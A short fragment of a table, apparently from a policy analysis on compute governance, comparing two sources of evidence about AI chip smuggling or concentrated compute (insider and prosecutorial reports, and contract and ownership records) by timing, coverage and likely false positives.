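| Insiders, journalists and prosecutors | Usually months to years after | Perhaps a quarter of smuggled chips | Some, because allegations can be wrong |
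| Pooled contracts and ownership records | Before use, if they existed | Leases and affiliates, but not informal influence | Probably many, because large customers have ordinary reasons to rent |
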